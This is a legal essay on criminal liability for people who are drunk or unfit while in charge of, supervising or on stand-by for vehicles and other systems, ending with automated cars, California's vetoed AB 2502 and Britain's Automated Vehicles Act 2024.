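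Two High Court judges heard his appeal and disagreed, so three judges heard it again. In 2003 they quashed his conviction by two to one. Lord Justice Clarke, in the majority, treated the likelihood of driving as the essence of the offence. The Act therefore allowed a court to convict a man without being sure that he was likely to drive. Clarke accepted that preventing drunk driving was a legitimate aim, but he did not think the legal burden was necessary to achieve it, because prosecutors could prove a real risk of driving from the facts in the great majority of cases. As LCCSA records, the majority used the Human Rights Act to read the defence as imposing only an evidential burden. Mr Justice Henriques dissented because he regarded the offence as part of the special regulation of drivers, although he accepted that it was partly punitive.

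The House of Lords unanimously reversed that decision in 2004. As Glover explains, Lord Bingham held that the likelihood of driving was not an ingredient of the offence, which had originally made no mention of it. He was willing to assume that the defence infringed the presumption of innocence, but still considered it a proportionate response to the deaths and injuries that unfit drivers cause. Parliament could have kept the offence without any such defence. Lord Carswell added that the defendant was best placed to know whether he was likely to drive.

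The Lords disagreed only about a terrorism case that they heard at the same time. It is a crime to belong to a banned organisation, but a member has a defence if the organisation was not banned when he joined and he has taken no part in it since the ban. The majority held that the defendant bore only an evidential burden, because the offence was so broad that it could otherwise cover people who had done nothing blameworthy. Lord Rodger dissented. The majority evidently thought that a man drunk in charge of a van had done something blameworthy, whether or not he planned to drive.

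The Lords' decision is hard to defend on preventive grounds alone. If the only reason to punish a sleeper is that he might drive, the prosecution should have to prove that he might. Glover instead treats the offence as a kind of licence condition. People who choose a lawful but dangerous activity, such as driving or running a factory, can expect regulation, and he thinks they can be taken to have accepted the burden of proving a defence. This is reasonable up to a point, since drivers choose to drive and know that the law regulates them closely. But few of them have heard of this burden, and a legislature could justify almost any rule for drivers by saying that they had accepted it.

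### Sleeping in the car or driving it

A drunk man leaving a pub, with his car outside, can drive home, sleep in the car or leave without it. Leaving without it is best, but sleeping in it is much safer than driving. If the law punishes him for sleeping in the car as well as for driving it, he has less reason to choose sleeping over driving.

Suppose, for illustration, that the police would catch a drunk man on one in a hundred short drives home, but on one in twenty nights asleep in his car, because he would be there for eight hours. Sleeping in the car then carries five times the risk of arrest. If he cares only about punishment, he does better to drive unless the penalty for sleeping there is less than a fifth of the penalty for driving. Britain's lighter penalties for being in charge of a vehicle while drunk reduce this problem. Driving also risks a crash, which should worry him more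 than arrest.

The statutory defence is of limited help because it suits a man who has booked a taxi and was not going to drive anyway. The man most likely to be choosing between the driving seat and the back seat has no taxi, no friend to collect him and no clear idea of when he will be sober. The man in *Thompson*, whose acquittal the High Court quashed, was in much the same position.

Andrew Ashworth has expressed some sympathy for a person who has a few drinks and decides to sleep in the back of the car. Glover thinks this sympathy is misplaced, because being drunk in charge of a car is blameworthy in itself. He compares the sleeper to a butcher who sells bad meat without knowing it. In 1910 a judge asked whether the butcher or the public should take the risk of the meat being unsound, and chose the butcher. Glover thinks the drinker should likewise take the risk of being convicted even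 though he would not have driven. The comparison works only if convicting sleepers makes the public safer, and the prospect of conviction could endanger the public by persuading some of them to drive home.

The offence may lead some drunk people to drive home instead of sleeping in the car, but how many is an empirical question. Glover points out that neither court in *Sheldrake* mentioned the road casualty figures. Those figures would not have settled the question, because they do not show why a drunk driver decided against sleeping in the car. The offence probably does most good early in the evening, when a sober person who knows about it can decide to leave the car at home. By closing time it may do some harm. The approaches in Maryland and Canada reduce that harm by sparing most people who are only sheltering in a car, but they also acquit a few who would have woken up and driven.

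### When the danger lies in doing nothing

The preventive argument assumes that the danger comes from a person using his control, but when a system acts by itself, the danger may come from his failing to use it. For example, the law hopes that a man in a parked car will sleep rather than drive, but sleeping is dangerous if the car is driving him home and needs his help.

Some simple algebra shows how the two dangers fit together. Let *n* be the chance that the system needs the person to intervene on a given journey. Let *f* be the chance that he fails to do so when needed, and *w* the chance that he intervenes wrongly when he should have left the system alone. The extra chance of a mistake because he is drunk is then:

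*n* × (*f* when drunk − *f* when sober) + (1 − *n*) × (*w* when drunk − *w* when sober)

A parked car never needs rescuing, so *n* is zero and only the danger of wrongful use remains. Suppose instead that a car needs help on one journey in a thousand, and that a sober person would miss one such moment in ten and a drunk person six in ten. Drunkenness then causes one extra missed intervention every two thousand journeys. If it also makes the person grab the wheel needlessly once every five hundred journeys, needless interventions are four times as common as the extra missed ones. These numbers are invented, but they show that the old worry about wrongful use remains when a machine takes over. As the machine becomes more reliable, needless intervention makes up a larger share of the danger.

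The case for acting early is stronger for autonomous systems than for ordinary cars. A police officer can see a drunk driver set off, but a person who fails to stop a machine may look the same before, during and after the moment when he should have acted. Waiting until then will usually be too late, so it makes sense to check his fitness beforehand.

How serious the harm is depends on the system. A car can kill people whether the mistake is acting or failing to act. A bookkeeper who drinks at lunch while her AI agent pays invoices will more likely cost her employer some money. Only a much greater danger would justify making her drinking a crime.

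It is also less clear what the unfit person should have done, since a moving machine may be safer with a drunk overseer than with none. Punishing him simply for keeping a power that might still save somebody would be perverse. He deserves blame for starting the machine while unfit, or for getting drunk while it depended on him and nobody fit could take over. The learner driver's supervisor is a human example. The High Court treated him as in charge of the car in a judgment published by The National Archives. A drunk supervisor is dangerous largely because he may fail to step in.

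Husak's control requirement fits cases of unused control well. In an example he borrows from R. A. Duff, a man is standing innocently beside a valuable vase when a child playfully takes his arm and swings it towards the vase. The man could easily resist but does not, and the vase breaks. Husak thinks it is fair to hold him responsible because resisting was easy, whether or not letting his arm swing counts as an act. It would not be fair if the child had been too strong or too quick for him. Similarly, a person who had half a second to stop a machine had no real control over the crash, drunk or sober. The law could still punish him for being drunk on duty, which he did control, but it should not blame him for the crash.

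In Britain, a man who is unfit to drive can escape conviction for being in charge of a parked car by proving that he was not going to touch the controls. This defence does not suit an autonomous car that may require him to take over, because the same evidence would help to show that he was dangerous. A suitable defence would have to be that the system was unlikely to require him to take over while he was unfit.

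The person in the seat would also find it hard to prove that an automated system was unlikely to need help. Lord Carswell thought it fair to put the burden of proof on the driver because the driver knows best whether he was going to drive. But whether an automated system was likely to need help is a question about its design and its record of failures, and the company that built it will usually know far more about those than the person in the seat.

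## Duties on people who supervise other people

A learner driver's supervisor, like the person in a self-driving car, can endanger others by doing nothing. For more than a century, courts and legislatures have had to decide what to require of people who can stop someone else from causing harm. Some rules make such a person an accomplice if he lets an offence happen. Others require him to be sober, rested or alert, whether or not anything goes wrong.

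### The owner beside the driver

In *Du Cros v Lambourne* (1907), the prosecution could not prove whether a car's owner or the only other person in the car had driven it dangerously. According to the Law Commission's *Participating in Crime* (2007), a report on the law of accomplices in England and Wales, the court upheld the owner's conviction because, even if he had not been driving, he was an accomplice who had the power to stop the other person from driving dangerously.

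The next year, an MP asked whether the Metropolitan Police would consider prosecuting a master who was in the car when his chauffeur committed an offence. The Home Secretary, Herbert Gladstone, answered that the police would be prepared to proceed against the owner "should the circumstances justify such a course" (Hansard, 1908).

The Court of Appeal's *Webster v R* (2006) sets out those circumstances. Webster, who had not been drinking, was driving friends home when he stopped and let one of them, Westbrook, drive, although Westbrook had been drinking all day. Westbrook reached about 75 miles an hour on a country road before the car went through a hedge, and a passenger, Mark Tansey, died. A jury convicted Webster of aiding and abetting causing death by dangerous driving. He was sentenced to five years in prison, longer than the three and a half years Westbrook got after pleading guilty.

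The Court of Appeal quashed Webster's conviction. If the prosecution relied on his failure to intervene, it had to prove that he knew Westbrook was driving dangerously and that he still had an opportunity to intervene once he knew. A jury could then infer from his inaction that he was associating himself with the driving. The trial judge had not asked the jury whether there was such an opportunity. Webster would have needed only a moment to shout at Westbrook to slow down, but the appeal judges could not say when he should have done so. They drew on *Dennis v Pite* (1968), an Australian case in which a car's joint owner may not have noticed the danger until it was too late.

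Under this rule, an owner can be convicted only if he knew the car was speeding, not merely because he should have noticed. An owner who falls asleep in the passenger seat is therefore safer from conviction than one who stays awake and watches the speedometer, so a rule that requires knowledge gives people little reason to pay attention.

The prosecution had also argued that Webster was guilty simply for handing the wheel to a drunk man. The judges held that he was guilty on that basis only if he had foreseen that Westbrook was likely to drive dangerously. They relied on earlier murder cases about joint criminal ventures, which the Supreme Court disapproved in *R v Jogee* (2016). Simester and Stark explain in *Overwhelming Supervening Acts* that *Jogee* abolished "joint enterprise liability". Foresight is now only evidence of an intention to help or encourage. The part of *Webster* about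 failing to intervene seems to have survived, since a lecture published by the Criminal Bar Association (2016) after *Jogee* still cites it for the point that a person under a duty to act can encourage an offence by doing nothing.

### The learner's supervisor

A learner driver's supervisor is there to intervene, whereas an owner only has the right to. In *Rubie v Faulkner* (1940), a learner pulled out to overtake on a bend while his supervisor said and did nothing. The High Court upheld the supervisor's conviction for aiding and abetting careless driving. Mr Justice Hilbery reasoned that the law requires a supervisor because it assumes that a learner is not fully competent. The supervisor therefore has a duty to make up for this as far as he reasonably can, and to that extent he takes part in the driving.

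The duty does not make a supervisor guilty of everything he fails to prevent. In *Martin v Regina* (2010), a learner supervised by Martin lost control on a bend and hit another car. The learner and a passenger died, and the other driver was seriously injured. Martin said it had not occurred to him that the driving called for a warning. The Court of Appeal allowed his appeal against his convictions for aiding and abetting.

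According to the Law Gazette, the judges suggested that a jury in such a case should have to be sure that the learner committed the offence of causing death by dangerous driving. It should also have to be sure that the supervisor knew the driving fell far below the standard of a competent and careful driver, knew he had an opportunity to stop it, and deliberately did not take it. Finally, it should have to be sure that he intended his inaction to assist or encourage the learner to drive that way, and that it did encourage the learner. Few supervisors who freeze or daydream would meet these conditions. The court did not order a retrial, partly because an over-inflated tyre, which Martin could not have known about, had contributed seriously to the crash.

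A supervisor can be liable without being in the car. In *J F Alford Transport* (1997), the managers of a haulage company were accused of letting drivers falsify the records of their hours. The Court of Appeal quashed their convictions, but it held that a manager did not have to be present to be guilty if he knew of the offence, could control the driver and deliberately decided not to. Wanting to keep the drivers happy would have been no defence.

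### Control over a source of danger

These cases are exceptions to the general rule against punishing omissions, and the Law Commission divides such exceptions into two groups. Some people have a legal duty to act, such as a security guard who deliberately leaves a door unlocked for burglars. Others are only entitled to control someone, such as a publican whose customers keep drinking after hours. The Law Commission puts the car owner in *Du Cros* and the learner's supervisor in *Rubie* in the second group, although Hilbery plainly thought that the supervisor had a duty.

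The Law Commission recommended that people should be liable as accomplices if they fail to take reasonable steps to discharge a duty, but not if they merely fail to use an entitlement. It gave the example of a householder who wakes to find a stranger in his garden, believes the stranger is about to assault someone, and goes back to bed when the stranger tells him to. His conduct is callous, but the Commission thought it too harsh to convict him for failing to be a Good Samaritan. Requiring people to act also restricts their freedom more than forbidding them to act does.

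This argument is persuasive for the householder, who did not choose to have a violent stranger in his garden, but weaker for the car owner, who let somebody else control a dangerous machine. Many legal systems treat control over a source of danger as itself a reason for a duty. In German criminal law, for example, the keeper of a dangerous dog must restrain it, and if he does not, a court can hold him responsible for the bite much as if he had caused it by acting.

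English criminal law imposes a similar duty on people who create a danger. In *R v Miller* (1983), a squatter fell asleep holding a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering, and moved to another room without doing anything about it. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson. He had started the fire by accident, but once he realised what he had done, he had to take the steps within his power to deal with it. Unlike an accomplice, he could be liable without intending to encourage anyone. A person who switches on a machine and then sees it going wrong is arguably in Miller's position, but the duty begins only when they become aware of the danger.

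### Drunk beside a learner

None of the accomplice cases required the supervisor to be sober. In *DPP v Janman* (2004), a High Court case, the prosecution relied instead on the ordinary offence of being in charge of a car while over the alcohol limit. Police had stopped a car driven by a woman with a provisional licence. Her partner, Darren Janman, was in the passenger seat and told them he was supervising her. His breath contained 78 micrograms of alcohol per 100 millilitres, more than twice the limit.

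The magistrates acquitted the supervisor because nobody had proved that he held a full licence or had the experience the regulations require. The High Court told them to convict him. It held that he was in charge because he was in fact supervising, whether or not he was qualified. Otherwise, a drunk supervisor could have avoided conviction by also being unlicensed.

Janman also argued that there was no likelihood of his driving, because his partner was a good driver. The judges replied that Parliament requires supervision because it does not yet regard learners as competent to drive alone, so a learner's skill will not normally be enough for the defence. They also interpreted "driving" broadly, to include the kind of help a supervisor might have to give if the learner got into difficulties. They cited *Williamson v Crow* (1995), a Scottish case in which a husband's defence failed because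 he accepted that he would straighten the wheel when his wife was heading in the wrong direction. Since the House of Lords decided *Sheldrake*, later in the same year as Janman's case, a supervisor has also had to prove the defence.

The defence can still produce strange results. In *Sheldon v Jones* (1969), a man was supervising his wife as she drove home from a club, with another passenger sitting between his knees. Just before a collision, he tried to reach the brake with his foot but could not use it effectively. The magistrates accepted that there was no likelihood of his driving, and the Lord Chief Justice let their finding stand, although he said he might have come to a different conclusion. Having the passenger between his knees may well have helped the man's defence, even though it made him a worse supervisor.

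New South Wales avoids these arguments by making it an offence for the holder of a full licence to sit next to a learner who is driving if the licence holder's own blood alcohol concentration is 0.05 or more (Sydney Criminal Lawyers, *Section 110 Road Transport Act 2013*). The prosecution does not have to prove that the licence holder was in charge, and the section has no exception for someone unlikely to take over. But it applies only to licence holders, so Janman might have escaped conviction there.

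In New South Wales, a learner driver's supervisor who is over the alcohol limit faces the same maximum penalties as a drink-driver, including up to 18 months in prison for a first offence at 0.15 or above. *NSW learner driver's supervisor nabbed with sky-high alcohol content* (Davies) describes a case in Tumbarumba in which the learner passed a roadside breath test but the 58-year-old supervisor allegedly gave a reading of 0.180. Police charged the supervisor and suspended her licence. The law allows the supervisor a little alcohol but the learner none, which is slightly odd because the supervisor is there to deal with whatever the learner cannot.

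### Stand-by duty

An airline pilot on stand-by at home can commit an offence by drinking, even though she has no aircraft to control. Part 5 of Britain's *Railways and Transport Safety Act 2003* makes it a crime to perform an aviation function, such as flying or air traffic control, or an activity "ancillary" to one, while over the alcohol limit or impaired by drink or drugs. Ancillary activities include holding oneself ready to perform the function if called upon, "in accordance with the terms of an employment or undertaking".

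The duty therefore depends on an agreement to be available. A pilot on holiday may be just as able to fly as her colleague on stand-by, but she may drink because she has not agreed to be available. The pilot on stand-by cannot argue in her defence that the airline was unlikely to call. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, eight times the maximum for being drunk in charge of a car.

The alcohol limit for pilots, cabin crew and air traffic controllers is 9 micrograms per 100 millilitres of breath, about a quarter of the limit for drivers in England. Licensed maintenance engineers have the same limit as drivers because, according to the official notes to the *Railways and Transport Safety Act 2003*, they do not necessarily need to react as quickly in an emergency. It is sensible to base a fitness duty on how fast a person may have to act rather than on whether they touch the controls.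 Air traffic controllers, for example, can only give instructions but have the same limit as pilots.

Similarly, a person in Australia with 0.02 grams or more of alcohol per 210 litres of breath must not perform a safety-sensitive aviation activity or be "available to perform" one (Colin Biggers & Paisley, *Alcohol conviction for pilot upheld by ACT Supreme Court*).

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's fitness-for-duty rules (10 CFR Part 26), as rewritten in 2008, distinguished between scheduled workers and those called in unexpectedly. Workers had to abstain from alcohol for at least five hours before a scheduled shift and throughout it. A plant that called someone in unexpectedly had to ask whether they were fit for work and whether they had drunk alcohol within that five-hour period. If they had, the plant had to establish that they were fit, for example with a breath test, before giving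 them the job. It could not punish them for drinking, since they had not known they would be working.

The call-in rule restricts people's free time much less than the British stand-by rule does, but it works only if there is time for a check between the call and the task. Someone who may have to act within seconds of an alarm needs to be sober before it sounds.

To address fatigue, the 2008 rules also limited operators and certain other workers to 16 hours of work in any 24, 26 in any 48 and 72 in any seven days, with minimum breaks between shifts. A plant could waive the limits in some circumstances, such as to prevent a danger to the reactor.

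A sober and qualified operator may still not be paying attention. On 31 March 1987 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Philadelphia Electric Company to shut down its Peach Bottom nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, after finding that control room staff had been sleeping or otherwise inattentive on duty, particularly on the night shift. The reactors did not run again until 1989. The staff had breached a readiness duty, and the commission acted on that breach even though there had been no accident. Shutting down the plant was a more direct remedy than punishing the staff.

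### Authority inside organisations

The president of a company usually cannot intervene personally. He has to rely on subordinates and may not know what they are doing. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the US Supreme Court considered the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors had found signs of rodents in the company's Baltimore food warehouse. They wrote to Park, and found more signs when they returned. Park said he had checked that the responsible staff were dealing with the problem. A jury convicted him of violating federal food law, and he was fined $50 on each of five counts.

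The Supreme Court upheld Park's conviction six to three. The prosecution had to show that his position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or promptly correct it, and that he had failed to do so. It did not have to prove that he knew about the violation, that he intended it, or that anyone fell ill.

A manager could, however, offer evidence that he had been powerless to prevent or correct the violation, and the prosecution then had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had the power. This rule is more generous to defendants than the English rule in *Sheldrake*. It also means that a senior title is not enough to make someone liable if they could not have done anything.

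Military commanders can be responsible for far worse crimes, but the law requires more proof against them. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, applies to a commander with effective control over forces that commit crimes such as genocide or war crimes. He must have known, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing the crimes or about to commit them. He must also have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within his power to prevent or repress the crimes, or to report them for investigation. The crimes must have resulted from his failure to control his forces properly. The knowledge requirement is stricter for civilian superiors, who must have known of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

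Distance can weaken a commander's power to act. In 2018 the International Criminal Court's Appeals Chamber acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese commander whose troops had committed crimes in the Central African Republic. The majority held that the trial judges had paid too little attention to how hard it is for a remote commander to investigate crimes when his troops are in a foreign country. The measures "within his power" depended on what he could actually do from where he was.

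### What each rule requires

| Rule | Power | Knowledge | Fitness | Readiness | Failure to act | Resulting harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner beside the driver, *Du Cros* and *Webster* | Right to control the driver and a chance to use it | Knows of the dangerous driving | No | No | Yes | Driver's offence |
| Learner's supervisor as accomplice, *Rubie* and *Martin* | Supervising, with a chance to intervene | Knows of the bad driving | No | No | Yes, deliberate under *Martin* | Learner's offence |
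| Learner's supervisor in charge, *Janman* | Supervising in fact | No | Alcohol limit | No | No | No |
| New South Wales, section 110 | Full licence and the seat beside the learner | No | Alcohol limit | No | No | No |
| British aviation staff | Aviation role, or an agreement to stand by | No | Alcohol limit and no impairment | No | No | No |
| US nuclear rules of 2008 | Specified work at a plant | No | Alcohol, drugs and fatigue | Partly, through limits on hours | No | No |
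| Company manager, *Park* | Authority to prevent or correct the violation | No | No | No | Yes | Violation, but no injury needed |
| Military commander, Article 28 | Effective control | Knew or should have known | No | Partly, by keeping informed | Yes | Crimes by his forces |

A supervisor can break the rules on fitness without failing at anything, and fitness is irrelevant under the rules that punish failure. A drunk supervisor who lets a learner crash may therefore be guilty of being drunk in charge but not of helping to cause the crash. These rules are harsh on a drunk supervisor whose learner drives perfectly and lenient on a sober one who isn't looking.

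### From learners to machines

Hilbery's reasoning about learners applies quite well to a machine that still needs a human. If the machine cannot be trusted to drive alone, someone fit for the task has to make up for its weaknesses. The *Webster* requirement of a real opportunity to intervene is even more important with a machine, because it may give less warning than a friend who has been speeding for a mile.

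The accomplice rules are much harder to apply to machines. A learner driver's supervisor is guilty as an accomplice only because the learner has committed an offence, and a machine cannot commit one. The Law Commission also explains that encouragement must be capable of acting on the other person's mind, so an owner who sits in silence cannot encourage a machine. A separate doctrine covers people who commit crimes through an innocent agent, such as a courier who delivers a bomb believing it to be a birthday present. It hardly fits someone who merely fails to stop a machine, because the sender of the bomb causes the explosion deliberately.

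A supervisor can ask a learner driver whether she is tired, tell her to slow down before a bend, and hear in her voice that she has not seen a lorry. In *Janman*, the prosecution argued that giving a learner instructions could count as driving if the supervisor could reasonably expect her to follow them. Some machines also accept spoken or typed instructions, but a car's software may give no sign that it has missed something. A human supervisor has probably made most of the learner's mistakes himself, so he knows what to look for. He may not recognise a machine's mistake until it is too late to intervene, and under *Webster* he would then not be guilty.

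The fitness rules do not have this problem, because they do not depend on anyone else's guilt. A legislature could require a person on stand-by for a machine to be sober on much the same terms as a pilot on stand-by for an airline. The *Janman* approach to the defence is harder to transfer. Janman could not rely on his partner's skill because the law assumed that she was not yet competent to drive alone. If a government has approved a car to drive itself, the law assumes that the car is competent, so a drunk person in the front seat has a much better argument that he was not going to drive.

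## Drunk or unlicensed in a car that drives itself

A drunk person in an automated car can argue that the car was driving, a defence that the man asleep in his van did not have. How well this works depends on how much of the driving the system does, and on whether the offence is driving, operating or merely being in charge of the car.

### Driver assistance

At least two American drivers blamed their Teslas in the late summer of 2026. Weiss (2026), in *Tesla driver blames 'self-driving' tech for 80-mph work-zone DUI*, reports that a man who drove through roadworks on an Arizona interstate at 80 miles an hour said the car's self-driving technology was at fault. He went to jail for driving under the influence. A month later, a man in Florida insisted that he had not been driving under the influence because his Cybertruck was driving, according to 101.5 The Vibe's *WTH?* (2026).

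In November a Tesla in self-driving mode hit two lit arrow boards that were directing traffic around roadworks in Indiana. Construction Equipment's *Drunk Driver Puts Tesla in Self-Driving Mode, Hits Arrow Boards* (2026) reports that nobody was hurt and that police arrested a woman whose blood alcohol level was 0.14 per cent. She faces charges of operating a vehicle while intoxicated and reckless driving in a work zone. The reckless driving charge makes little sense unless she, rather than the car, was the driver.

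At Level 2 the human is still the driver, because he has to supervise the system throughout. SAE's public chart of the levels describes a person using Level 2 features as driving, even when his feet are off the pedals and he is not steering. A New Jersey appeal court had reasoned similarly about cruise control in *State v Packin* (1969), where a motorist blamed the device for his speeding. The court upheld his conviction, because a motorist who entrusts a task to an automatic device is still driving and still responsible if the device fails.

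Level 2 leaves the human to notice hazards and react to them, and alcohol impairs both abilities. The system may also hide how drunk the driver is. Police often spot drunk drivers because their cars drift out of lane. A car that stays in its lane may give police no reason to stop it until it meets something it can't handle. This may be why the trouble in both Arizona and Indiana came at roadworks.

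### Leaving the driver's seat

A man named Wang, from the Chinese province of Zhejiang, had been drinking. He fitted a device that imitated the grip of hands on the steering wheel, switched on the assistance system, moved to the passenger seat and fell asleep, according to The Star's *China top court says drivers responsible despite autonomous technology* (2026). China Daily (2026) reports that the car stopped near his destination and blocked the road, and that passers-by called the police.

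In September 2025 a court convicted Wang of dangerous driving and jailed him. It also fined him 4,000 yuan (about $574), according to Caixin Global's *China's top court rules drivers are liable for cars with assistance systems* (2026), which describes the car's assistance system as Level 2 and notes that there was no accident. The difficult question was whether he could be guilty of dangerous driving when he was not physically controlling the car. China's Supreme People's Court endorsed the conviction on 13 February 2026, reasoning that the system "cannot replace the driver as the primary driving subject". Drivers therefore remain criminally responsible while assistance is on, according to ECNS's *China's top court rules drivers liable even with assisted driving activated* (2026).

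The court published the ruling as a "guiding case", number 271 according to the Chinese news site Huanqiu. Chinese courts should refer to the main points of a guiding case when they hear a similar one, although they are not formally bound by precedent as English courts are. The blog Supreme People's Court Monitor quotes a former judge, Guo Feng, who calls guiding cases "de facto binding".

The court's remark about the "driving subject" is more a conclusion than a reason. A better reason is that Wang set the car moving, knew it needed somebody at the wheel, and made sure nobody was there. The device is good evidence that he knew this, since he would have had no use for it in a car that didn't need a driver.

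Moving to the passenger seat would have helped Wang if the car had been parked. In Maryland or South Dakota, it would have suggested that he was using the car for shelter and did not mean to drive. But in a moving car that needs supervision, leaving the driver's seat makes him more dangerous, whether he is drunk or sober. In 2018 an English court banned a Tesla owner from driving for 18 months for sitting in the passenger seat on the M1 motorway with Autopilot on. The case did not involve alcohol. He pleaded guilty to dangerous driving, so no judge had to decide whether he was driving.

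### California's attempt to define "drive"

In 2018 a Tesla driver passed out on San Francisco's Bay Bridge with a blood alcohol level more than twice the legal limit. When he woke, he told a highway patrol officer that he had not been driving drunk because the car was "on autopilot". Eight years later Gail Pellerin, a member of the California State Assembly, cited the case as a reason for her bill, AB 2502. She said such incidents were becoming more common and blamed companies that exaggerated what their cars could do.

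The bill was about the verb "drive". California's Vehicle Code defines a "driver" as a person who drives or is in actual physical control of a vehicle, but the drunk-driving offences use only the verb, which no statute defines. Under *Mercer*, the prosecution must prove a deliberate movement of the vehicle. The standard jury instruction, as quoted by the Senate Committee on Public Safety, requires that the person cause the vehicle to move "by exercising actual physical control over it". A man who presses a button and lets software steer has certainly caused his car to move, but it is less clear that he did so by exercising physical control.

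The first version of Pellerin's bill, introduced in February 2026, would have extended the definition of "drive" to include the "volitional movement" of a vehicle with SAE Levels 0 to 3 of automation. The definition would have applied to drunk driving, with or without injury, and to vehicular manslaughter while intoxicated, which can carry ten years in prison or more. It would also have applied to the reckless driving charge that prosecutors sometimes accept in place of a drunk-driving charge.

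In March the Assembly Committee on Public Safety pointed out that the bill might change little, since any deliberate movement of a vehicle already counted as driving. The committee also worried that a list ending at Level 3 might imply that nobody could be guilty of driving a Level 4 or Level 5 vehicle. Its example was a drunk passenger in the back of such a vehicle who moves to the driver's seat and starts to steer. Existing law may well cover that passenger, but the bill could have let his lawyer argue that the law no longer did.

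This problem arose partly because the bill assigned an SAE level to the vehicle, but an SAE level describes what a system is doing at the time. A car with a Level 4 system is effectively at Level 0 once its owner switches the system off and drives.

The Assembly passed the bill in April by 74 votes to none. The bill still used the SAE levels when the Senate committee considered it on 30 June, but the Senate replaced them on 2 July. The new text covered a vehicle with engaged "driver support features" that require a person to supervise it and to steer, brake or accelerate as needed for safety. It expressly included features that require a person to take control on request. On 21 August the Senate added an exclusion for features that need no supervision and will not prompt anyone to take control.

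| What the system expects of the person | February text | July text | August text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant supervision | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Must take control when asked | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| May ask, but stops safely if nobody responds | Not mentioned | Unclear | Unclear |
| Never asks | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The third row of the table is a gap. A Level 4 car may prompt its occupant to drive when it is about to leave the area it can handle, and park itself if he ignores the prompt. The definition would not clearly cover him, because the car does not require him to take control. He would not qualify for the exclusion either, because the car does prompt him to do so.

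The new label was also unfortunate. SAE's chart uses "driver support features" only for Levels 0 to 2. It calls Level 3 an "automated driving" feature and describes the user as not driving while the feature is engaged. Legislators were therefore applying SAE's label for driver support to automated driving features as well, without defining the term.

No version of the bill explained what "volitional movement" means when software moves the car. Suppose a woman chooses to start the car while sober, switches on a system that may need her help and then drinks a bottle of wine. A court would probably hold that she is still driving for as long as the system depends on her, but the bill would have left that for the court to decide.

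Motoring clubs, many police associations, Mothers Against Drunk Driving and the Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office supported the bill. The motoring clubs argued that Level 3 users must respond to a request to take over, often within seconds, and that an impaired person cannot do so safely. No organisation submitted arguments against it. The Senate passed the bill by 40 votes to none on 25 August, and the Assembly accepted the Senate's changes the next day by 79 to none.

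Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 27 September 2026. In his veto message he agreed that drivers should not escape responsibility by switching on partial automation. But he objected that undefined terms such as "driver support features" would leave officers, prosecutors and courts to settle "complex questions about a vehicle's software and capabilities" before deciding whether somebody had been driving. This could make dangerous drivers harder to convict. He also said that the incident behind the bill had ended in a conviction, so existing law could deal with such drivers. He invited the legislature to try again in 2027 with a framework that covered different vehicle technologies and traffic offences consistently.

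Newsom's objection to the wording is a good one, particularly for the August exclusion. A man at the wheel of a Tesla could have claimed that his software needed no supervision, and the prosecution would have had to prove otherwise. The Bay Bridge conviction is weaker support for the veto. It shows that California can convict a drunk person using driver assistance, but not what would happen to somebody using a Level 3 system or riding in the back of a Level 4 car. California still has no statute that decides the case of a back-seat rider who never touches a control that moves the vehicle, and the Senate committee had warned that deliberate movement may be "very difficult to establish" against him.

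Both houses had passed the bill by much more than the two-thirds majority that an override requires, but legislators rarely override a veto.

### Conditional automation in Britain

The British Parliament avoided most of these arguments by simply declaring that certain people are driving. Section 46 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, in the Part headed *Criminal liability for vehicle use*, defines the user-in-charge of a vehicle by three conditions:

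1. The government has authorised the vehicle as an automated vehicle, with a feature that needs a user-in-charge.
2. That feature is engaged.
3. The individual is in the vehicle and in position to control it, but is not controlling it.

The last condition is close to a statutory definition of latent control, and it applies regardless of SAE level. A user-in-charge will often be using what SAE calls conditional automation, but his legal status depends on how the government has authorised the feature.

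Under section 47, the user-in-charge does not commit an offence that arises from "the way in which a vehicle is driven". If the car runs a red light, for example, he is not guilty of running it. Under section 47(4), the way a vehicle is driven includes the use of signals and lights but not "the condition or qualifications of the driver". A user-in-charge therefore has no immunity from offences that concern being drunk, disqualified or unlicensed.

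Section 49(1) takes the user-in-charge, for the purposes of any enactment, "to be the driver of, and driving ...". A drunk user-in-charge therefore cannot defend himself by saying that he was only in charge of the car. Despite his title, he commits the offence of driving over the limit, which carries heavier penalties than being in charge over the limit.

He also loses the defence that there was no likelihood of his driving, so he can be convicted even if his car was taking him home and he had no plans to touch the wheel. This is sensible, since he might have had to take the wheel.

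Because a user-in-charge is deemed to be driving, the offences of driving without a licence or with poor eyesight will apply to them, as well as the drink and drug offences. The licence and eyesight offences do not cover a person in charge of a parked car. A blind person therefore cannot lawfully be a user-in-charge, however well the car drives.

Section 49(2) limits the rule that deems the user-in-charge to be a driver. The law applies to him as it would to a driver who acted as he did, but it does not treat him as having caused what the car did by itself. Suppose that he is drunk and the car, while driving itself, kills a cyclist. He is still guilty of drink-driving, but he is normally immune from a charge of causing death by careless driving while under the influence, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. This is because section 54 counts every offence in the opening sections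 of the Road Traffic Act 1988, including that one, as arising from the way a vehicle is driven. He loses the immunity if an exception applies, such as having ignored the car's demand that he take over.

The man who got into the car drunk deserves punishment for being unfit, but the cyclist's death does not make him any more unfit. If the car had given no warning, the law would not have expected a sober user-in-charge to intervene either. The cyclist's family may still think the maximum of six months in prison far too little.

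Parliament also legislated for cases like Wang's. Under section 49(3), a user-in-charge who moves out of reach of the controls remains liable as if he were still within reach, until somebody else takes over or the feature is disengaged. Section 53 creates a separate offence, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison, of using a vehicle on a road when nobody is controlling it or in position to do so. The offence does not apply if a licensed operator is overseeing the journey and the car has an authorised feature that needs no user-in-charge. Wang's car had only driver assistance, so he would probably have committed the section 53 offence.

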